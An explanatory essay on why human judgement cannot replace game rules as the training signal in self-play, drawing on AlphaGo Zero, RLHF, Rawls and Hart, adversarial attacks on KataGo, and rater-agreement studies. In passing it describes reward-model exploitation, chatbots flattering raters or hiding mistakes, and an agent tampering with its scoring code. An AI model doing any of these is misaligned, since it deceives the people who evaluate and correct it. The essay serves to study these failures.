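# Why human evaluation cannot play the role of game rules

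## How the end of a game anchors self-play training

In self-play, a computer program learns from games against copies of itself. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) lists backgammon, Go, chess, poker and Stratego among the board and card games in which programs trained this way have reached or passed human level. The best-known result is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that the AI company DeepMind described in 2017. It began with random moves, studied no human games, and after three days of training won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

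AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go without anyone telling it which moves were good. It had the rules, which determine who has won once a game is over. Much of what people want from AI systems has no such rules. Writing a summary that is fair to the article, or giving advice that is kind as well as accurate, is a value-laden task, meaning that someone has to judge what is good, fair or worth having to say whether it was done well. Developers mostly handle such tasks by asking people which of two outputs is better and training on the answers. Whether human judgement can replace the rules in this way, and let a system surpass human level as AlphaGo Zero did, depends on what the end of a game does in the training loop.

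### The basic terms

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes so that the actions that led to higher reward become more likely. The program's *policy* assigns a probability to each available action in every situation. The *value* of a situation is the average reward the program would collect by following its policy from there on. Computing this average exactly is infeasible in a game as large as Go, so programs use a *value estimate*, a learned prediction of the score that an unfinished attempt will get at the end. In Go the reward arrives once, when the game ends, and until then the program has only predictions of it. The *terminal check* is the procedure that gives the final verdict on a finished attempt, and all the training signal derives from it.

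A program can also train on its own improved play. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) named this method *expert iteration* in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. The apprentice is a neural network that picks moves quickly, and the expert is a slow search that looks ahead through possible continuations, guided by the apprentice. The apprentice plays itself to produce positions, the expert finds better moves for those positions, and the apprentice learns to imitate the expert. The improved apprentice then makes the next search stronger. Anthony and colleagues tested this on Hex, a game where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A search guided by the network won 97% of its games against the same search without it, whereas doubling the amount of plain search gave a win rate of only 56%. Their final program, which learned from scratch, beat MoHex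 1.0, a former champion program, in about three games out of four when both used the same number of search steps.

When no program can compute the reward, developers can learn one from people. They show raters pairs of outputs, record which one each rater prefers, and use this data to train a *reward model*, a neural network that predicts human preferences. The policy then trains against the reward model's scores, because consulting raters at every step would be far too slow and expensive. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

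### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

AlphaGo Zero is expert iteration on a very large scale, though DeepMind's team arrived at the method independently. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the loop as follows:

The network takes in a board position s and outputs a pair (p, v). The list p gives a probability for every move, including the pass. The number v estimates the position's value for the player to move, from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win), so v = 0 means an even game and (v + 1)/2 is the estimated chance of winning.

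A tree search then improves on p. From the current position, the program simulates 1,600 lines of play in about 0.4 seconds. At each step of a line, it adds the average value that earlier simulations found for each move to a bonus, which is large for moves that have a high probability in p and that the search has seldom tried. It picks the move with the highest total. When a line reaches a position new to the search, the network evaluates it, and the program includes that value in the averages for all the moves that led there. After the simulations, the program converts the number of visits to each move into a new set of probabilities, π, which are usually much better than p. In DeepMind's final ratings, the network had 3,055 Elo points when it played the move it rated most probable without lookahead, and the full program had 5,185. A gap of 200 points means that the stronger side wins three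 games in four.

The program plays both sides of a game, drawing its moves from π, until both sides pass or the game reaches its maximum length. It then scores the final board by the rules and labels every position with z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.

Finally the network trains on the stored triples (s, π, z). It adjusts its weights, θ, to reduce the loss

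l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the squared difference between the predicted result and the actual one. The term −πᵀ log p is the cross-entropy between the search's move probabilities, π, and the network's, p. It is smallest when p equals π, so minimising it moves the network's probabilities towards the search's. The last term, with c = 0.0001, penalises large weights to keep the network from memorising its games. A new version of the network replaces the current best in generating games only if it wins more than 55% of a 400-game match between them. The cycle then repeats. The three-day run generated 4.9 million games.

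The network learns its move probabilities, p, from the search probabilities, π, but the search that produces π uses p and the network's value estimate, v. On its own, this loop would train the network only on results derived from its own estimates. The rules of the game add outside information. They determine the legal continuations, score the few simulated lines that reach the end of a game and, most importantly, supply z, the final result of each self-play game.

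DeepMind's handling of resignations shows how much training depends on the game result z. To save computing time, the program gives up games that look clearly lost, and in those games its own evaluation decides the result instead of the final board. Silver and colleagues could rely on that evaluation only because they kept checking it against games played to the end. In a tenth of the games, they switched resignation off and counted how often the program would have given up a game it could have won. They set the resignation threshold so that this happened less than 5% of the time.

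They also trained a network of the same design on human games. It was better than the self-taught network at predicting both professionals' moves and who would win their games. But it was the weaker player, and the self-taught program beat it within the first day of training. The self-taught program also moved away from human play in its standard corner sequences. Well into the run, its favourite was one that human professionals also often play, but it later dropped that sequence for a variation of its own, without anyone having to approve the change.

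### A mistake that the endings correct

Suppose the network looks at some position and outputs v = +0.6, an 80% chance of winning for the player to move. Suppose also that this is badly wrong: when the program plays on from there against itself, that player loses seven games in ten. The average of z is

0.3 × (+1) + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4

With v at +0.6, the average squared error over these games is 0.3 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.7 × (−1 − 0.6)² = 1.84. With v at −0.4 it would be 0.84. No other value of v does better than that, since the games really do come out both ways and a single number cannot match both results. The general rule is

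average of (z − v)² = variance of z + (average of z − v)²

The network cannot change the variance, so it can reduce the error only by moving v towards the average of z. The slope of the error at v = +0.6 is 2 × (0.6 + 0.4) = 2. If each training step lowered v directly by a tenth of the current slope, v would go from 0.6 to 0.4, 0.24 and about 0.11, and would fall below zero on the fifth step. A real network adjusts weights that thousands of positions share, so v changes less smoothly, but training still pushes it towards the average as long as the two differ.

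The search also helps correct v's errors by steering play towards positions that v overrates, where the results of the games expose the mistake. Underrating a position is harder to correct, because the program might never reach that position. Silver and colleagues addressed this by adding random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search, so that the program may try any move.

The outcome z records who won a game between two copies of the current player, which may not reflect the position's true value. If both copies overlook the same clever reply, the average of z will be too high for a while. But z always records the winner correctly, so once the search finds that reply, the resulting defeats count as losses and v falls.

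### The same mistake with human opinion in place of z

The method of learning a reward from people took its modern form in Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train programs on goals that nobody knows how to write down as a formula, such as a robot's scrambling an egg. In their experiments contractors watched pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game and picked the better one, usually within three to five seconds. A reward model learned to predict the picks. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards the model assigns to two clips, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

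exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

which is the principle of chess ratings, applied to clips instead of players. The policy trained to maximise the predicted reward while new comparisons kept coming in, and the fresh comparisons mattered, because they kept the policy from exploiting weak spots in the reward model.

The program learned most of the tasks with between half an hour and five hours of human time and no access to the true reward. On some tasks it did better than a program trained on the true reward, possibly because people gave credit for partial progress. Human verdicts can therefore work as a training signal, though in these tasks a non-expert could see at a glance which clip was better.

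The overrated Go position could stay overrated if a reward model replaced z and its raters were decent amateurs with the same weakness as the network. Perhaps the position has a wall of stones that looks strong but is worth little. The program plays ten games from there and, by the rules, loses seven. The reward model, which scores how good a finished game looks to people like the raters, marks eight of the ten as wins. The average label is 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, which the network already outputs, so the gap and the slope are both zero and v does not change.

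Playing more games does not help, because every new batch averages +0.6 again. The average squared error is now 0.64, lower than the 0.84 that the best possible estimate leaves under the real rules, so the network seems to have improved when judged by its training error. The search keeps steering towards the imposing wall, p learns to follow π, and the program gets better at reaching a position from which it loses.

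If the raters share only part of the mistake, so that the labels average +0.1, v falls to +0.1 and stays there. The value estimate settles at the average of whatever is used as the training target, and training cannot remove the difference between that average and the real one.

Raters may also mark down a strong move because it looks ugly or pointless to them, and the program then learns to avoid it. Silver and Sutton argue that when an expert judges an action without waiting for its consequences, the agent cannot find strategies that the expert underrates, so human judgement limits how good the agent can become. If DeepMind had trained AlphaGo Zero on the verdicts of professionals, they would have had to approve of its new corner variation on first sight for the program to learn it.

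In Go, someone would notice the error, because anyone who doubted the reward model could count the board and see seven defeats. For advice or a fair summary, there is often no independent result to check the reward model's scores against.

### Karpathy's thought experiment

Andrej Karpathy, a former researcher at OpenAI and Tesla, gave the best-known version of this contrast in an August 2024 post titled *RLHF is just barely RL*. He asked readers to imagine training AlphaGo the way developers were then training chatbots. The developers would show people two Go positions and ask which they liked better. After collecting perhaps 100,000 such comparisons, they would fit a reward model to what he called the "vibe check" and train the program to reach positions that the model scored highly.

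Karpathy gave two reasons why this would not have produced interesting results. First, people's impressions of a position could be misleading, because a position people like may not lead to a win. Second, the program would soon find bad positions, unlike any in the comparisons, to which the reward model happens to give a very high score. He thought the second problem was much worse, and he saw it in language models too. A language model trained for too long against a reward model may start answering with strings like "The the the", which for some reason get a very high score. Developers can add those answers to the training data as bad examples, but the language model then finds others, so in practice developers stop training after some hundreds or thousands of steps.

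Of Karpathy's two troubles, the misleading impression is arguably the more serious obstacle to replacing rules with human judgement, because it would remain even if tireless people judged every position in person. Nonsense with a high score is a fault in the copy of the raters. The raters would reject it on sight, and so would a better copy.

Karpathy's set-up is also a little unfair to people. His raters look at positions in the middle of a game, so they are doing the job of the value estimate. If the same people were asked who won a *finished* game of Go, they could count the score and would nearly always be right. The comparison still holds for his own examples, a chatbot's joke or summary, because there is nothing to count later and the rater's impression is the final result.

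Karpathy still saw some use in human feedback. Most people who could not write a good poem about paperclips can pick the best of several, so a model trained on their choices can write better ones than they could. This fits what Christiano and colleagues found with their robots. The model is still limited by what people can recognise as good, but that limit is higher than what they can produce.

Karpathy also wrote in the post that nobody had yet convincingly shown real reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain, at production scale. Five months later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, described a model that learned to reason by working on mathematics and programming problems. A simple program computed its rewards by checking the final answer, which the model had to put in a fixed place. DeepSeek's researchers avoided neural reward models for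 this work because they had seen models learn to exploit them in large training runs, the same problem Karpathy had complained about. In December, Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025) described training on checkable rewards as the "de facto new major stage" in building a language model, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the dominant approach for reasoning models and for agents.

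This spread has moved the boundary but not removed it. Of the tasks on Karpathy's list of hard cases, rewriting Java code in Python now looks fairly tractable, since a program can run tests on the result, but telling a joke does not. In the last stage of training its model, DeepSeek brought back reward models built on human preferences, for helpfulness and safety, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later editions cover the model. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that reasoning models still use large amounts of human feedback. A statistical survey with the same title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), treats checkable rewards as a complement to human feedback, which is still necessary where tasks are subjective or depend on context.

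Developers have looked for tasks whose final result a program can check, and have done very well on the ones they found. For the remaining tasks, they still use a model of human opinion where AlphaGo Zero's loss uses z, the outcome of the game. What would have to be true of human verdicts for them to serve the same purpose as z?

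## What the rules of a game supply

Human verdicts can replace z only if they have the properties that make z so useful in training. The rules that produce z have five such properties, which are easy to confuse because board games nearly always have them all. First, the rules define what winning is, so they cannot be wrong about who won. Second, they always give the same verdict on the same final board. Third, they give a verdict on every finished game, however badly both sides played. Fourth, nothing the players do on the board can change the rules. Fifth, each verdict takes almost no computation.

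### What each property does in training

Because the rules define what counts as winning, the game's outcome z contains no labelling errors, and the value estimate has a correct target. The program also cannot cheat by winning in an odd way, because any win under the rules is a real win. Developers conclude that something is wrong with the reward when a chatbot gets a high score for "The the the", but nobody concluded this when AlphaGo Zero found a new corner sequence.

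Because the same board always gets the same result, any variation in z comes from the play. DeepMind relied on this when it compared versions of its network. A new version had to win more than 55% of a 400-game match. If two players are equally strong, each wins about half the games, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, so the threshold was two standard deviations above an even score. Silver and colleagues chose such a margin to avoid promoting a version on luck alone. If the scoring had also varied randomly, they would have needed more games to tell improvement from luck, and if the scoring standard had drifted over the weeks, more games would not have helped.

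In AlphaGo Zero's first games, both sides chose their moves at random. A Go teacher would have little to say about those games, but the network had to learn from them. A judge who can assess only competent attempts can't teach a beginner until the beginner has become competent some other way.

The rules also stayed the same however long the program trained. DeepMind's second run, with a larger network, produced 29 million games in 40 days. If a judge open to influence had decided those games instead, the players would have had 29 million chances to flatter, confuse or wear them down.

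The three-day run needed about 19 results a second. A person who spent one minute judging each of its 4.9 million final boards would need roughly 82,000 hours, or about forty years of full-time work. Judging the boards from the longer run would take about 240 years. A reward model avoids most of this work, but it adds its own errors to those of the raters.

A reward model with fixed weights has four of the five properties. It gives the same answer the same score every time, it can score any answer, nothing in an answer changes its weights, and it takes little compute to run. But its score does not make an answer good, and that is enough for training to go wrong in the way Karpathy described. So the most important property is probably the first, that the rules define what winning is.

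### The argument in steps

The case against putting human verdicts in the place of rules runs as follows:

1. In a self-play loop, the terminal check is the only source of information about which finished attempts are successes. Search and value estimates carry its verdicts back to earlier moves.
2. Training therefore moves the program towards attempts that the check accepts, whether or not they are successes.
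3. To take a program far beyond its judges, the check has to stay reliable on attempts that the judges could not have produced, and on millions of them, which the training process has selected for scoring well.
4. The rules of a game manage this. They cannot be mistaken about who won, they are consistent, they cover every finished game, play does not affect them, and they are cheap enough to apply every time.
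5. On a value-laden task, a human verdict can be mistaken about whether someone did the task well. People also contradict themselves and each other, cannot assess some attempts at all, respond to the behaviour of the system they are judging, and need time and pay.
6. The proposed remedies, such as pooling many judges, having AI systems debate each other, or using a test instead of a judge, either leave a human verdict at the end of the process or leave out the part of the task that depends on values.
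7. So human evaluation cannot do for value-laden tasks what rules do for games.

The conclusion is only that human feedback cannot support the kind of open-ended improvement past human level that AlphaGo Zero showed. Such feedback can still be very useful, as it was for Christiano and colleagues' simulated robots.

One could object that a check that is right most of the time is good enough if its mistakes are hard to exploit, or that one of the remedies works better than the sixth step allows. These objections are partly empirical. A more philosophical one is that human verdicts on value-laden tasks cannot be mistaken either, because a good summary is simply one that people judge to be good. Assessing that objection requires distinguishing verdicts that make something a success from verdicts that only report that it is one.

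### Rules that create what they judge

*Two Concepts of Rules* (Rawls, 1955) describes two views of rules. On the "summary" view, rules record how people have decided similar cases. Rawls imagines someone who decides, after considering one or more cases, that it is best not to tell a fatally ill person what the illness is, and makes this a rule. Illness, questions and answers all existed before the rule. The rule saves time, but anyone may set it aside when a case looks different, because it only guides a decision that people could have reached without it.

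On the "practice" view, the rules define an activity, and certain actions exist only within it. People can throw a ball, run or swing a bat outside a game of baseball, but they can steal a base or strike out only within one, because the rules give these descriptions their meaning. This is what Rawls means when he calls the rules of a practice logically prior to particular cases. It also explains why a batter cannot ask for an exception. If he asks "Can I have four strikes?", people will assume he wants to know the rule, and if he explains that four would be best on this occasion, they will take it as a joke.

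The philosopher John Searle later gave the distinction its usual terms in *Speech Acts* (1969). Regulative rules, such as those of table manners, govern behaviour that would exist anyway. Constitutive rules create new kinds of behaviour and typically have the form "X counts as Y in context C". In Go, having the larger score when both players have passed counts as winning. No one can discover that a player who met this condition really lost, because winning consists only in meeting it.

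Most instructions a developer might give raters are rules in Rawls's summary sense. "Prefer the shorter answer" is good advice in many cases, but a sensible rater will notice the exceptions. An answer can be too long even if no one has written a rule about length.

Rawls's main purpose was to separate justifying a practice from justifying an action within it. One can argue that baseball would be a better game with four strikes, but that is an argument about the practice, and a player at bat can't settle it. Similarly, the rules of Go determine who has won but not whether the game is worth playing. People had settled that before AlphaGo Zero existed, so training it didn't require answering that question. For advice or a summary, the judgement about what is worth having has to be made again in each case.

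### A scorer who is final but fallible

In most games that people play, someone has to apply the rules, and that person can make mistakes. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, the legal philosopher Hart (1961) used this fact against sceptics who held that the law is whatever the courts say it is.

Hart starts with a game that has no official. The players apply the scoring rule themselves and mostly agree. Then they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. In one sense, "the score is what the scorer says it is" from then on, because no player's own count can alter the result. But the scoring rule is the same as before, and the scorer's duty is to apply it. A scorer who is drunk, dishonest or honestly mistaken may record a run when the batsman never moved, and that run counts even though the ruling is wrong. The players can add a right of appeal, but a fallible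 person still decides the last appeal.

Hart then describes a game he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is the scorer's choice, so the scorer cannot make a mistake. Hart thinks people might get some amusement out of it if the scorer were reasonably consistent, but it would be a different game from cricket.

A *constitutive standard* is one whose verdict makes something a success, so the verdict cannot be mistaken. In cricket this standard is the scoring rule, and in scorer's discretion it is the scorer's choice. A *tracking verdict* is evidence of a success that exists independently of the verdict, so it can be mistaken. The cricket scorer's ruling is a tracking verdict, even though it is final.

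Every terminal check has that kind of authority in training, because the network adjusts to whatever label it receives. Like Hart's scorer, a rater who compares two summaries makes a final judgment on each pair, but that judgment may be wrong.

Hart also points out that a cricket player who says the score is 120 is applying the scoring rule unofficially, just as the scorer applies it officially. In scorer's discretion, the same statement can only be a prediction of what the scorer will say. A reward model is likewise a prediction of what raters will say. For a program that trains on it, the task is a game of scorer's discretion, even if the raters were doing their best to apply a standard.

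A developer could define a good answer as one that raters approve. Raters could then never be wrong, but the task would have changed. A chatbot that learned to flatter its raters, or to hide its mistakes from them, would be doing the task well. Few people would accept that description, least of all the raters. Someone who prefers a summary and then finds an invented quotation in it will normally call the preference a mistake, which makes sense only if the preference was meant to track something other than their own approval.

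The reply that human verdicts cannot be mistaken holds only if the verdicts define quality, and in that case the program is learning to win approval, which is a different achievement from the one people wanted. If the verdicts instead measure quality, they can be wrong, and training will exploit their errors. Some verdicts, such as those of an election, may avoid both problems because their authority does not depend on being right, but a rater's opinion of a summary is not obviously one of them.

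Hart's account complicates this. General rules have clear cases and doubtful ones, and whoever applies a rule to a doubtful case has to make a choice. A rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers cars, but the people who made it may never have considered an electric toy car. When the case comes up, they have to decide how much peace and quiet matters against the children's fun, and the decision makes their aim more definite than it was. For standards as broad as a "fair rate" for an industry, Hart thinks there is often no single correct answer, only reasonable compromises. Fairness in a summary may well be similar. Raters would then be recognizing what fairness requires in clear cases, such as the invented quotation, and partly deciding what it requires in doubtful ones.

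Hart thought that rules could settle every case in advance only in a world with a finite number of features, where people knew all the ways these could combine. He added that our world is not like that. A Go board meets these conditions because it has 361 points, each black, white or empty.

### Two ways to score a game of Go

Even so, human players do not usually score Go by a mechanical rule. Players take turns placing stones on the points of the board, and a player captures and removes a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass. By then, the board usually has some stones that their owner could not save if play went on. Players call these stones *dead* and normally don't bother to capture them.

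Under Japanese rules, the two players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting the score. They have a reason not to play on until everything is clear. A player's score consists of surrounded empty points and captured stones, so filling in one's own territory to make an unnecessary capture can lower it. Human players who cannot agree usually either continue the game until the matter is clear or ask a referee, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022).

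The players' agreement about which stones are dead is a tracking verdict, because whether a group can escape capture depends on the possible continuations. Two beginners may agree that a group is dead when a stronger player would have saved it, and they will still score the game on that basis. So human Go contains a small version of Hart's scorer. This causes little trouble because competent players rarely disagree about dead stones, and when they do, they can play on and find out.

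Tromp-Taylor scoring, which programmers use for computer Go, doesn't require players to agree on which stones are dead, because it counts every stone still on the board as alive. A player gets one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty intersection from which paths along empty intersections reach only that player's stones. A short program can compute the result from the final position with no knowledge of Go strategy.

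AlphaGo Zero trained on Tromp-Taylor scoring. Silver and colleagues explain that scores under Chinese, Japanese or Korean rules are "not well-defined" if a game stops before the players have settled the boundaries of their territories. Random players often stop in such positions. They may both pass in the middle of a fight, or reach 722 moves, twice the number of points on the board, at which DeepMind's program ended a game. DeepMind had to score those games too, and random players cannot sensibly agree on which stones are dead. The team went back to Chinese rules for tournament and evaluation games. Strong players settle their boundaries before they stop, so Chinese and Tromp-Taylor scoring should almost always give the same winner.

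DeepMind trained its Go program under Tromp-Taylor rules, which differ slightly from the rules people play by, so that every finished game would have a definite result. The scoring is always correct under those rules, but it can give the win to a player whom anyone at a Go club would call the loser.

### The program that passed too early

Wang and colleagues showed that this difference could make a very strong program lose games. They studied KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, which learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. They trained a second program, the adversary, against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to see how it would respond to a position, but it had no access to the network's weights and could only place a stone or pass, as in ordinary play.

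The first adversary wins by securing one corner and scattering stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo surrounds them. A human player would consider the scattered stones dead and KataGo far ahead. KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. But under Tromp-Taylor scoring, the scattered stones are alive, and the empty points around them count for neither player because they connect to stones of both colours.

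As an invented example, suppose each side has 40 stones on the board. The adversary has used 12 of its stones to wall off a corner with 48 empty points and has scattered the other 28. The remaining 233 points are empty, and each connects to stones of both colours. A human would remove the scattered stones and give KataGo 40 + 28 + 233 = 301 points and the adversary 60. By Tromp-Taylor scoring, KataGo gets 40 points for its stones, and the adversary gets 60 + 28 = 88. The 48-point gap is far larger than the usual compensation of 6.5 points for moving second. KataGo could have won by continuing to play and capturing the scattered stones, which would not have lowered its score under this way of counting.

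This adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's strongest network playing without search, a network that plays about as well as a top-100 European player. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it loses to human amateurs. Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo's code so that KataGo could pass only when its remaining legal moves were all inside territory it could no longer lose. After that change, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

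As a side effect, the change left the modified program unable to pass in positions where passing is the right move because whoever plays first in a certain area loses stones there. In one example, the original KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the modified version makes the losing move and loses by 25.5. When Wang and colleagues trained another adversary against the modified version, the adversary learned to set up such positions repeatedly.

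Wang and colleagues rejected the explanation that KataGo was following human conventions, by which it had already won. They had turned off KataGo's optional settings for more human play. They used a slightly modified form of Tromp-Taylor scoring, and the network had trained on that form at least as often as on any other set of rules. Still, KataGo's training mixed many rule sets, and its developer estimated that this one had made up a few per cent of the data, rising to perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. The network receives the current rules as part of its input, but training under other rules may still have affected its play.

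In *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, a talk on the limits of such programs, Haque, Husna and colleagues call the early pass an implementation bug and an oversight by the programmer. The fault was in the player, whether in the network or the code around it. The scoring procedure worked as usual, and everyone could agree that KataGo had lost under it. This agreement made the problem easy to state, and a test of 1,000 games could show whether the repair had worked.

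### Defeats that no scoring rule would reverse

For their better-known result, Wang and colleagues trained a new adversary against the repaired KataGo. It induces KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo then loses under any of Go's scoring rules. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the repaired version when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games against the original KataGo examining ten million positions per move. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

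One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

Here the value estimate had stayed badly wrong through an enormous amount of self-play, although z was correct in every game. KataGo seldom built these rings when playing itself, so the results of those games did little to correct the estimate. Scoring every finished game correctly makes it possible to correct such errors, but does not ensure that training will do so.

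KataGo's developer tried to supply the missing games. From December 2022, 0.08% of the program's self-play games started from positions with a ring, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a per cent. The original adversary soon lost nearly every game. But after further training, the adversary used a variation on the same attack to win 47% of its games against a May 2023 network that searched 4,096 positions per move.

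In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later versions of KataGo. One new adversary beat the network of December 2023 in 65% of games at the same search setting, again with a ring. Another beat it in 91% of games at a lower search setting by using a different weakness. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture, because Go forbids a move that repeats an earlier board position. The network receives this rule as part of its input and still makes the mistake. A third adversary won 56% of games against the network of May 2024, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

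Tseng and colleagues also tried two defences of their own. First, they alternated between training attackers and defenders for nine rounds. The final defender beat the earlier attackers but lost 81% of games to a new one that had used less than 5% of the defender's computing power. They then built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, and ring attacks beat that too. They suspect that self-play itself is the cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself has little incentive to explore positions that both sides misjudge.

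These results weaken any claim that game rules are sufficient for reliable play. They do not strengthen the case for human verdicts, because a fallible judge would add scoring mistakes to the gaps in exploration. They also show that constitutive standards have the advantage of letting a much weaker player prove the program wrong. For example, an amateur who captures the ring has won, regardless of KataGo's estimate.

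Haque and colleagues did something similar with mathematics, using Go endgame positions that divide into independent parts, which an exact solver can analyse completely. In 120 positions that White can win by half a point, the solver won every game as White. KataGo, with a small search, won 109 and lost 11. In one position, they let KataGo search up to 200,000 positions, and it never found the only winning move. It estimated the chance of winning at 30% to 34%, but the correct figure was 100%. Accepting these results doesn't require trusting the solver's judgment, because the rules determine what counts as a win.

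### A rule and the software that applies it

One objection is that rules can be corrupted too. In training, a program does the scoring, and programs have bugs. An AI system with access to the machine might also change the recorded result without winning. Rules and human judges may therefore seem to differ only in how easily they can be corrupted.

The objection is right about the software. Tromp-Taylor scoring is a rule that assigns a result to every possible final board. The code that runs during training is a physical process meant to compute that result, and it may fail. In Hart's terms, the code is the scorer. Its output is a tracking verdict. Hart observes that a game can survive a few bad rulings, but that players who keep accepting frequent bad rulings are no longer playing the same game. Similarly, if a bug counted every corner point ten times, the network would become very good not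 at Go but at a different game in which corners are worth ten points.

But the bug would not change who had won under the rules of Go. Anyone who suspected it could count the points on a final board by hand, or write a second scoring program and compare the two on a million boards. Each check takes little effort, and neither requires playing well. When the two programs disagree, the rules determine which one is wrong. People can find and repair corruption in the software by checking it against the rules, which the corruption has not changed.

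AlphaGo Zero could not change the rules by playing, partly because it could only place stones or pass, and no sequence of those moves alters the scoring code. An AI agent that writes and runs programs on the same computer as its scoring software might be able to alter that software, so sound training depends on keeping the software secure. This is a serious engineering problem, and it affects checkable tasks such as programming as much as any other.

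With human raters, securing the process would not be enough. Even if no one tampers with anything, the raters are honest, and the software records their choices perfectly, they may still prefer the less fair of two summaries. A developer who doubts the verdict has no board to recount and can only ask the same people to look again or ask other people. That helps only if the new verdicts don't repeat the mistakes of the old ones.

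## Random and systematic error in human verdicts

Asking a second person corrects some mistakes but not others. A rater who loses concentration makes a *random error*, which varies from one verdict to the next and shrinks when a developer averages independent verdicts. A rater who mistakes confident prose for accurate prose makes a *systematic error*, which recurs with the same kind of answer. Other raters may make the same error, in which case the average contains it too.

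Human raters make both random and systematic errors. A training run uses many thousands of verdicts, and if the errors mostly cancel out, a judge who is only fairly good might still train a model to behave correctly. This is nearly true for random error.

### How often raters agree

Since nobody has the correct verdicts for a value-laden task, researchers measure agreement instead of accuracy, either between raters or between one rater's first and second verdicts on the same item.

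Some of the most careful comparisons come from *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work. On 220 tasks, experts ranked unlabelled pieces of work from their own occupation, spending over an hour on average per comparison. Two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader that OpenAI trained to imitate them agreed with them 66% of the time.

People do not agree with themselves much more often than they agree with each other. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two chatbot replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one reply in each pair used stored information about them. Ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 pairs, or 68%. The rate was 74% for pairs where they had first called one reply much better,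 and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, so the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. Still, participants were judging answers to their own questions, and the researchers had picked questions on which the two replies differed substantially.

Researchers often measure agreement between raters with an intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that the raters have in common. It is 1 if they agree perfectly and near 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to score 360 AI replies on mental health for eight qualities, and the correlations ran from 0.09 to 0.30. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where one might expect safety rules to produce agreement. Interviews suggested that much of their disagreement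 came from coherent but different clinical philosophies, for example about how directive a reply should be, rather than from random error.

Agreement also depends on which quality people judge. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated AI emotional support. They agreed well on how far a reply soothed the user (a chance-corrected score of 0.80) but much less on how far it endorsed what the user said (0.40, with a wide margin of error). In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), people rated AI interpretations of things other people had said, and the single-rater intraclass correlations were about 0.49 to 0.55.

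Some studies found more consistent ratings. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators scored 300 AI responses, and the average correlation between two annotators was 0.967. Correlations are high when some responses are plainly good and others plainly bad, so the annotators might still have disagreed on close calls. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, and their ratings were stable when they saw the same pair later in reverse order. Judging similarity depends much less on a person's values than judging which response is better.

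Under some generous assumptions, agreement can be turned into accuracy. Suppose every comparison has a right answer, each rater finds it with probability a, and the raters' mistakes are independent. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

rate of agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

The equation gives an accuracy, a, of about 82% for GDPval's 71% agreement, and 80% for the 68% rate at which people agreed with their own earlier verdicts. But it also has a second solution, because raters who found the right answer only 18% of the time would also agree 71% of the time. If raters share their mistakes, agreement is even weaker evidence of accuracy.

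### Why a noisy judge can still lead to the right place

Taking the favourable solution for now, is 80% enough? Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how much error training can stand when a judge accepts or rejects each answer. Their result depends on *Youden's index*,

J = (share of good answers accepted) − (share of bad answers accepted)

A perfect judge has J = 1. A judge who accepts 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones has J = 0.5. At J = 0 the judge accepts good and bad answers at the same rate, so the verdicts carry no information about which are good. A judge who accepts 60% of good answers and 65% of bad ones has J = −0.05 and favours bad answers on balance, though this may seem like mere leniency. For a judge who picks the better of two answers with accuracy a, the equivalent figure is 2a − 1, so accuracies of 80% and 82% correspond to 0.6 and 0.64.

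Developers commonly use this training method for reasoning models. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and the judge gives each a 1 or a 0. The program subtracts the group's average from each score, divides the result by the group's standard deviation, and adjusts the model so that answers with above-average scores become more likely.

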